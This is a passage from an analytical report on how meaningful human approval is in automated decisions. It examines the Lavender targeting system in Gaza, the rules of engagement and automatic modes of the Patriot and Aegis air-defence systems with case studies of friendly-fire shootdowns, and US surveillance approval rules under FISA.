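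The check could catch very few of the errors the officers described. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Suppose an officer reviews 200 people, of whom 20 are not militants, and two of those 20 are women. He rejects the two women and approves the other 198, including 18 men marked in error. The error rate falls only from 10% to about 9%.

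An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour by the review-time formula (3,600 ÷ 20). If 10% of the targets are wrong and he catches none, he approves 18 wrong targets an hour (180 × 0.10 × 1). This assumes he works without a break, which B. did not claim to do. At 60 targets a day, he would spend 20 minutes on these checks and approve about six wrong targets.

The calculation also assumes that the error rate in the sample applied to everyone the officers reviewed. Even if the manual check was flawless, a sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. More importantly, the error rate would probably rise whenever the army lowered the score required to mark someone as a target, because people with lower scores have less in common with known militants. A wrong approval also did not necessarily lead to a strike. Some of the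 people wrongly approved may never have set off an alert at home, and others may have lived in buildings the army chose not to bomb.

One source defended the method by saying there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant. That is a persuasive reason to drop the old procedure, but not to skip a brief look at the evidence. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours each for 100 analysts, and hundreds of intelligence officers were working on targets.

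### Permitted civilian deaths

The army also limited how many civilians its officers could kill along with each target. Two sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. On several occasions, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One source said the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths in the attack on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

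A fixed limit saves time because nobody has to weigh the value of a particular target against the people around him. But it makes identification errors much deadlier. If 100 strikes on suspected junior militants each killed the permitted 20 civilians, then with a 10% error rate, ten of the strikes would kill 210 people, including the ten misidentified as militants, without hitting an intended target.

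Some of the testimony is hard to reconcile. One source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. Another said the limit of 20 lasted for most of his service. So it isn't clear how many strikes combined a Lavender listing, a 20-second check and the highest limit. The Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation, since +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

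### The orders of October 2023

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, describes an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each one. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and checked the orders with officers who knew their content.

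The order changed who had to approve a strike as well as how quickly it could go ahead:

| Strike | Who could approve it |
|---|---|
| Military target with up to 20 civilians at risk | Mid-ranking officer |
| Target too close to a sensitive site, such as a school or health facility | Senior commander |
| Hamas leader with more than 100 civilians at risk | Senior generals, sometimes political leaders |

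In earlier wars in Gaza, a strike on a junior fighter at home with 15 relatives would probably not have happened, because officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths and only rarely ten or more. After the order, a mid-ranking officer could approve such a strike without asking anyone more senior. In the American-led campaign against the Islamic State, General Peter Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, according to +972 Magazine.

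An order late on 8 October also limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. Military officials described the limit to the Times as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, saw a risk that officers would treat it as a quota. The leadership removed it after two days, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

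A senior officer told the Times that Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was in danger and feared that Hamas's allies in Lebanon would invade too. That is a good reason to delegate decisions about fighters attacking Israeli towns, but a weaker one for delegating decisions to bomb a low-ranking man asleep at home, because the army could often have found him again the next night. From November the military halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

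### How officers estimated who was inside

A mid-ranking officer's authority to approve a strike depended on an estimate of how many people were in the building, and Kingsley reports that the usual method was crude. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours.

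Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in the sector has fallen to a quarter of what it was. The model would estimate that 10 people remain, well within the limit. But if three displaced families have moved in, there might be 30, which should rule out the strike or send the decision to someone more senior. Three officers said the model didn't account for people crowding together in wartime. It also counted people whose phones had no power or signal as having left.

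The estimate could be hours old by the time of the attack. In November 2023 the air force bombed a building to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Because the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths afterwards, officers had almost no way to learn how accurate their estimates were.

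Officers in different units also checked identities to different standards. Some confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. This supports +972's central claim, but suggests that the 20-second approval was not the practice everywhere.

### The Israeli military's reply

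The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central allegations. Their most detailed reply is a public statement, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. They describe the Gospel as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. They say that neither selects targets by itself, and that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

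The IDF describe three human decisions before a strike. A trained analyst examines the sources independently and determines whether the person or object is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander from outside the intelligence team then considers legal, humanitarian and operational advice and decides whether to attack. Staff must take feasible precautions and assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike separately, never by category. The IDF also say that they regularly update and verify Lavender's data, and that the tools make analysis more accurate and reduce mistakes.

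In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database", not a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided. It said commanders must judge a strike's proportionality on the information available beforehand, not on its results.

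The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its methods were lawful. It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians. It also said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

### Where the accounts conflict

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, finds the two accounts partly compatible, since both describe software being used for an initial review of the data. They differ on what people did next, but the IDF mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be true if the army required independent analysis and units ignored that rule. The IDF's statement also refers to regulations "in force", which leaves open whether the same rules applied in October 2023.

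| Disputed point | Officers' accounts | IDF's account | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produced | A score for almost everyone in Gaza | Cross-referenced intelligence | Design documents and sample output |
| Whether a listing was enough | Yes, for junior militants or in some units | No | Orders from October 2023, and logs of which files analysts opened and for how long |
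| How officers weighed civilian harm | A fixed limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike | Strike files with the reasons for each approval |
| How often the software was wrong | About 10% in a sample | The tools reduce errors | The sample itself, and later checks on who died |

Some evidence that the IDF uses AI to identify militants comes from the military itself. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, so the IDF may be right about that database. But the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's broader denial that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one.

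A military spokesman insisted that Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found it unclear how such a list would differ from a list of Hamas members, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. There would be a real difference if analysts investigated each name before anyone approved a strike, but only the military has the logs that could show whether they did.

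### Who answers for a wrong approval

In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. Within days the military had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others for mishandling critical information and breaking the rules of engagement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The military later decided not to bring criminal charges because it found that the commanders' decisions "did not raise reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct", according to a PBS report published no later than August 2026. PBS also reported new criminal investigations into the killings of Hind Rajab, a Palestinian girl, and of Palestinian paramedics.

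The military could discipline the officers in the aid convoy case because it knew who they were and which rules they had broken. An officer like B would be harder to discipline. If his account is accurate, he followed the procedure by checking that each target was a man, so an inquiry comparing his conduct with his instructions would find nothing wrong.

### What such an approval is worth

On B.'s account, he failed the tests of information and time. He did not have to see why Lavender had chosen someone, and 20 seconds would not have been enough to examine the reasons. His competence hardly mattered, because recognising a man's voice takes no knowledge of intelligence or law. He also had little independence. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues had been encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. The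 IDF's separation of analysts from commanders should provide some independence, but a commander who relies on the analyst's finding can't correct it.

An approval like this still has some uses. The process can't continue without the officer's response, so he could stop it if the software began producing obviously wrong targets. He also catches the occasional woman mistakenly marked as a target. If the system logs his name and the time, investigators can later reconstruct what happened.

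A nominal check can also do harm, because a commander later in the process may take "approved" to mean that an analyst has studied the evidence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. A nominal check makes that choice harder to see, and it can leave a junior officer with the blame for a decision his superiors had in effect already made.

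The decisions that mattered most came earlier, when someone accepted a 10% error rate and someone else set the limit at 20 civilian deaths. Those people knew the figures and had the authority to refuse, but the published accounts don't name them. An army that wants to approve targets in bulk could at least require a named general to sign for the error rate, the score threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, with an expiry date for the permission. The 2024 American framework required much the same of officials who wanted to waive a safeguard on software.

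## Rules of engagement and air defence when there are seconds to decide

A warship's crew may have half a minute to decide whether to shoot at an approaching missile. No general or minister can approve a shot that quickly, so commanders decide beforehand what the crew may shoot at, through rules of engagement. These are orders that set out when, where and against whom a force may use weapons, and who may authorise anything beyond that. Israeli officers in Gaza applied such rules to targets that software had proposed, whereas air defence software can both apply the rules and fire.

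### How rules of engagement work

American forces abroad follow standing rules unless a commander issues different ones for an operation. These rules start from self-defence, so the commander of a ship or battery has the right and the duty to defend it against a hostile act, such as a missile launch, without asking anyone. The same applies to hostile intent, which means the threat of imminent force. Hostile intent is much harder to judge, because the crew must predict what someone will do. An aircraft that flies straight at a ship and ignores radio warnings may be attacking, or it may be an airliner whose pilots are listening to another frequency.

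A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile. Crews may then attack any aircraft they identify as part of that force, without first judging what it is about to do.

A commander who needs to go further requests extra measures, such as permission to fire into a neighbouring country's airspace. Under the American rules, some of these need approval from the president or the defence secretary, and others from a regional commander. NATO uses a list of permissions that its member governments approve, and British ministers approve the rules for British forces.

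Only the president can order a nuclear launch, but most other reserved powers in the American system can move down the chain of command when time is short. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the government let a few senior commanders order a hijacked airliner shot down if they couldn't reach the president in time. Germany gave its defence minister a similar power, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, partly because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

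### Turning a reserved power into advance authority

Suppose a fleet commander has reserved the power to fire on aircraft that have not yet attacked. Her ships expect drones and missiles overnight and won't have time to call her, so she gives them advance authority to fire at anything that meets five conditions. Each condition replaces a judgment that she would otherwise make herself, and a friendly jet could meet any of them:

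| Condition | The commander's order | How a friendly jet could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 40 km of the carrier | It is coming back to land |
| Time | 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Its mission runs late |
| Altitude | Below 300 metres | It is on its final approach |
| Target type | Software classifies it as a missile or attack drone | The software misreads its speed and path |
| Identity | It does not answer an identification signal | Its equipment, or the ship's, has failed |

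The last condition relies on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio query to an aircraft and checks the reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners don't carry the military codes and transponders break. A jet landing late at night with a broken transponder meets four of the five conditions, so its crew's lives depend on the software's classification.

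Commanders can also change a whole force's authority to fire with a single order. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. A change from tight to free therefore makes unidentified aircraft permitted targets.

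Changing one condition can give a commander much more power. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on drones over American bases. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a Department of War fact sheet, says the guidance replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace. ExecutiveGov reports that it removed limits that had confined defensive action to the base's boundary. If a round base has a radius of 2 km and its commander may now act up to 4 km from its centre, the area under the commander's authority is four times as large, and more of it lies over other people's property.

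### What a person approves on Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a land-based missile battery that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis is the combat system on many American warships. American Homefront Project (2025) compares its picture of the airspace to air traffic control, but Aegis also handles the ship's weapons. Both systems can run with more or less human involvement. Published descriptions name and count the Aegis settings differently, but the main differences are these:

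| Setting | What the software does | What a person approves | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, either system | Displays aircraft and missiles | The target and each launch | No shot |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Ranks threats and recommends shots | Each engagement | No shot |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires at threats that meet its criteria | The criteria and the switch to automatic | It fires |
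| Aegis, semi-automatic | Compares contacts with the captain's conditions and prepares a shot | Each engagement | No shot |
| Aegis, fully automatic | Fires at contacts that meet the captain's conditions | The conditions and their activation | It fires |

The Strategist's example of a Patriot battery that waits for someone to press "Confirm" describes its semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the crew can only stop it, which makes it more like a Phalanx gun. So an outsider who knows which weapon fired still doesn't know whether anyone approved the shot.

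In the automatic settings, the captain or battery commander approves a class of targets, possibly before any have appeared. This may be the most important approval the weapon gets, because the Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

### Thirty-two seconds for one missile

The time available for a decision depends mostly on distance and speed:

time to decide = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight time − processing time.

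Suppose a cruise missile flies just above the waves at 250 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The Earth's curve hides it from the ship's radar until it is 25 km away. The ship's interceptor averages 750 metres a second, and the crew want to hit the missile 10 km from the ship so they can try again if they miss.

| Time | Missile's distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 km | The missile appears on radar |
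| 10 s | 22.5 km | Software has a stable track and classifies it as a missile |
| 15 s | 21.3 km | It has not answered the IFF query |
| 47 s | 13.3 km | Last moment to launch |
| 60 s | 10 km | Interception |
| 65 s | 8.8 km | If the first shot missed, the crew launch a second |
| 74 s | 6.6 km | Second interception |
| 100 s | 0 km | The missile hits the ship |

The captain has 32 seconds to decide, from 15 to 47 seconds after detection. That is enough time for one or two questions, but not for a one-minute call to the fleet commander. If two missiles arrive together, the captain has 16 seconds for each.

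Against a missile three times as fast, advance authority is the only kind of approval that can work. The missile gets from 25 km to 10 km in 20 seconds, and the interceptor needs about 13 seconds to reach it, so the crew would have to launch about 7 seconds after detection, before the software has a stable track. Giving up the second attempt and intercepting the missile closer to the ship would gain only a few seconds.

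Most of the aircraft in the best-known mistakes were much slower than this, and their crews had longer to decide.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an early version of Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship shot it down with two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

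Captain Will Rogers had full authority to defend his ship. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Crew members told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a military identification code. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code.

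The inquiry thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread good data. A rival explanation is that they confused two aircraft. The system had given the airliner a new track number, so a crew member who entered the old one could have seen the altitude of a different aircraft, which really was descending. The explanations call for different remedies, because better training might help a frightened operator but wouldn't fix a confusing numbering system.

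Each further altitude reading would have shown the aircraft climbing, so more time might have helped, but only if somebody had checked the wrong report that several people were already repeating. A clearer display would probably have helped more. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes over time.

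Rogers told his superiors by radio that he intended to fire if the aircraft kept coming, and they agreed on condition that he warn it first. Their agreement added little protection because they relied on his ship's reports. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft on his own equipment and judged that it was not a threat, but the decision to fire did not require his approval.

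### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

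The British inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The battery was also working alone, without the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Waiting would probably have saved the crew, because the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. If the battery had been able to reach a headquarters with a list of returning aircraft, the headquarters might also have stopped the shot.

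On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, crews had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss to prevent another accidental shot. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and a battery still in automatic mode fired. If that is right, the officer may have meant only to prepare the battery, but his order left nothing to stop it from firing automatically.

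A second approver would probably not have saved White, because the headquarters coordinating the batteries also believed the track was a missile. The crew needed an independent source, such as a radar that had followed the jet since it left its carrier.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised IFF's poor performance, the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic operating style that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. Crews trusted Patriot partly because it was usually right, but even a rare mistake will happen several times in a large air campaign. If software misreads one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it will misread about four in 40,000.

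### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired two missiles, within about a minute, at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet (about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025)). The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

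The strike group faced a real threat. It had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, an American official told the defence news site TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). But the cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew also wrongly assumed that IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working properly. IFF had suffered repeated faults, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

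The captain had the authority to fire, but his information was poor. Task & Purpose reports that the investigation judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigation found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

The ship also had much better equipment than the Vincennes. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the ship's version of Aegis as one of the most modern in service, and calls the mistake more puzzling because the first jet was on a slow, predictable refuelling mission. The better sensors didn't help the crew, who were wrong about which aircraft were still flying.

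A second approver on the carrier might have prevented the mistake, because the carrier's staff could check which jets had landed. The strike group's lawyer was the first person there to notice that a supposed cruise missile carried the blue symbol of a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The second launch came about a minute after the first, so an officer whose only power is to stop the shooting has to use it almost immediately.

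The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates who challenge a captain they think is wrong. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. Rank makes such challenges difficult, and a sailor is unlikely to overrule a captain for the first time when a missile appears to be approaching.

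It is less clear who was held accountable for the mistake. The captain left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that he was relieved of command, while The Washington Times reports that he had finished a standard two-year tour. The latter adds that the redacted report doesn't show whether the Navy removed him for cause. A Navy official said the service had taken "accountability actions" but saw no obligation to publish them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk the group's worn equipment and limited practice had created.

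### Three F-15s over Kuwait

A similar accident happened on the third day of the 2026 war with Iran. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

US Central Command attributed the shootings to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested missile batteries on the ground. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles.

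These early, mostly anonymous accounts don't show whether software had misidentified the F-15s or whether the pilot had asked a controller for permission. If one pilot fired all three missiles, a controller with a wider picture of the airspace would have had up to three chances to stop him, but one who saw the same three unidentified aircraft would probably have let him continue.

### The counter-drone memorandum

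On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The barriers it aims to remove are mostly administrative, such as the need for permission to use a radio frequency, connect a device to a military network or field a weapon after a safety review.

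Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, so they have to weigh the danger of leaving a base undefended as well as the danger of the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov, any refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the counter-drone task force, and every approval needs a responsible owner and a deadline. Officials must also use test results from other services instead of repeating the work, and must give interim or conditional approval if tests show low or manageable risk. If they don't answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

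Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. The corrected copy removed references to a deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). It still requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

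The memorandum leaves the rules for firing unchanged. It refers to the "employment" of counter-drone systems, which can also mean using them against a drone. But existing policies on operational use remain in force, according to the Pentagon's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. These include policies under section 130i of Title 10, the law that lets the military act against drones that threaten certain sites in the United States. The memorandum's time limits also fit this reading, since a 30-day deadline would not help a crew that has 32 seconds to decide.

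The memorandum could still affect firing decisions indirectly. A crew might receive a system under an interim approval before anyone has tested it in crowded civilian traffic. The crew would follow the same rules of engagement but know less about when the system is likely to misclassify what it detects.

An agreement between five departments, announced on 9 November, provides a partial check. Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* reports that the agreement gives the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civilian flying, a role in assessing the safety of proposed systems. The agency can recommend changes or restrict the airspace around a system it considers unsafe.

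### Approving the instructions instead of each shot

In most of these cases a person decided to fire and was wrong, which weakens the idea that having a person approve each shot makes a weapon safe. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the human role should move to the commander's prior instructions. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Under meaningful human command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to act within them.

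They model this on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who borrowed from advance care directives, in which patients say beforehand which treatments they would accept.

Their main arguments are speed and resilience. Machines lose much of their advantage if they must wait for a person, and an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on. The earlier example of the supersonic missile supports the argument about speed, because no one could approve the shot against it in time. They also argue that someone is still responsible when a system is autonomous, since people make a chain of decisions before any system goes into use. This is true, but it helps an investigator only if someone has recorded who set the limits and why.

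The most serious objection is that conditions change after the commander gives the authority. Suppose an order relies on five assumptions, for example that IFF works and that all friendly aircraft have landed. If each has a 2% chance of becoming false in any hour, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is about 10% after one hour and 64% after ten (1 − 0.98^50). Nothing alerts the crew, because the order hasn't changed. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defence after the Houthis responded sooner than expected. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain enough that he called his superiors about it.

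A fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues illustrates the problem. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle and tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message doesn't reach the commander. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and he approves it partway through. They present this as mission command working well.

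It probably is for an ambulance, because the soldier needs a surgeon and the commander can still order the vehicle back. If a weapon exceeded its limits because it had lost contact, the commander's later approval could not undo the shot. The paper also gives a reason for caution about machines as subordinates. Its comparison of military doctrines rates a machine's ability to work from a commander's intent as "Yes and No" and rules out mutual trust.

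Advance authority needs its own limits. It could expire after a few hours, and lapse whenever IFF fails or friendly aircraft are due back. A ship under attack must still defend itself when its IFF breaks, so it could return to semi-automatic mode but keep automatic fire for contacts flying low at more than twice the speed of sound. No friendly jet coming in to land would fly that fast, and the crew have no time to decide about missiles that do. This would have protected the jets the Gettysburg fired on from automatic fire, though not from a captain's mistaken order. It might not have saved Lieutenant White, because the system that killed him had misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile.

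## Surveillance approvals in the United States and Britain

Surveillance law contains the oldest detailed approval rules in intelligence work. An agent who wants to tap a suspected spy's phone usually has days or weeks to get approval, unlike a warship's crew under missile attack. American and British law can therefore require several people to approve an action, and other officials can check the records afterwards.

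### Who signs an American warrant

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) specifies who must approve the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. A wiretap normally needs four people:

| Person | What they do | What they mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officer, usually an FBI agent | Applies in writing and swears to the facts | The investigation's files |
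| Senior national-security official, such as the FBI director | Certifies that the wiretap seeks foreign intelligence which ordinary methods couldn't reasonably obtain | The application |
| Attorney general or a designated deputy | Approves the application | The application |
| Judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Decides whether there is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | The application and the government's answers to questions |

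The judge is one of 11 whom the chief justice chooses from the ordinary federal courts. He or she usually hears only from the government, because the target doesn't know about the application.

These approvers have authority and time, and the judge is independent, but their information is limited because the last three mostly read what the first has written. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had once been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. All the required officials had signed the four applications, and judges had approved them. The inspector general's staff found the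 errors by comparing the applications with the FBI's own files, which the judges had not seen.

### Seven days to apply afterwards

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap before a judge sees an application. The attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. Someone must tell a judge at the time, and the full application must reach the court within seven days. If the judge refuses it, or nobody applies, the wiretap must stop. The government then generally can't use what it learned about Americans unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

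Even in an emergency, one of the government's most senior officials makes the first decision, and a judge reviews it within days. The review is an incomplete remedy because an agent who has already read a private message will still know what it said.

### Searching messages the agencies already hold

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The court approves the general rules once a year, but not the individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets for 2025. When a target corresponds with an American, the agencies also collect the American's messages to the target. FBI staff can search the part of the collection that the FBI receives for an American's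 name, phone number or email address.

For years, FBI employees often ran searches improperly. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists searches for people arrested during the protests of 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The donor searches were part of a "batch job", in which one employee can search for thousands of names with a single justification.

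In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which requires an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American's data before an FBI employee runs it. The FBI decided to accept approval only from lawyers. The employee must write down specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the system will not run the search until the employee enters the approver's name and the date. An employee can skip approval if the search could help prevent death or serious injury.

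The FBI's deputy director and a senior lawyer must both approve searches about elected officials, candidates, political organisations or journalists. For searches about religious organisations and their leaders, the law requires approval from an FBI lawyer. This was meant to be stricter than the ordinary rule, but the FBI requires a lawyer's approval for searches about any American, so searches about religious leaders now need no more senior approval than ordinary ones.

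Political appointees cannot take part in approving these sensitive searches, but the FBI's personnel division told the inspector general that the director is the FBI's only political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but he held a career-grade post and could approve searches about politicians. The ban depends on how an official was appointed, which is an imperfect measure of independence.

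His predecessor, Paul Abbate, seems to have been a demanding approver. He told the inspector general that he read each sensitive request in detail and considered whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Other witnesses said he asked for briefings and sent requests back to be narrowed. Some requests were pending for weeks or months, which several witnesses thought reasonable for such cases.

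### Fewer searches and fewer errors

The FBI searched for Americans' data 119,383 times in 2022, according to FBI statistics in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI counted 5,518 such searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year after the reform.

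The approval rule can't have caused most of this improvement, because the error rate had already fallen by two-thirds before Congress passed it. In 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that a search no longer included Section 702 data unless the user asked for it. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs and a written explanation in the employee's own words. The inspector general concluded that the approval rules had probably helped but did not try to measure how much.

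The errors that remained show what an approver can't catch. In the first year, reviewers examined about 9,089 searches for Americans' data and found that 127 had broken the rules, or 1.4%. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard:

| Reason | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing mistake in the search term | 37 |
| Limits on the search left out, such as a restriction to one type of case | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |

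In 50 of the 68 cases, the main problem was how someone ran the search. If a lawyer approves a search for "Jon Smyth" and the agent types "John Smith", the lawyer can't prevent the mistake, but software that copied the approved term into the search box could. Another 49 searches met the legal standard but had no lawyer's approval, and 23 of those took place in the first two months, when the rule was new.

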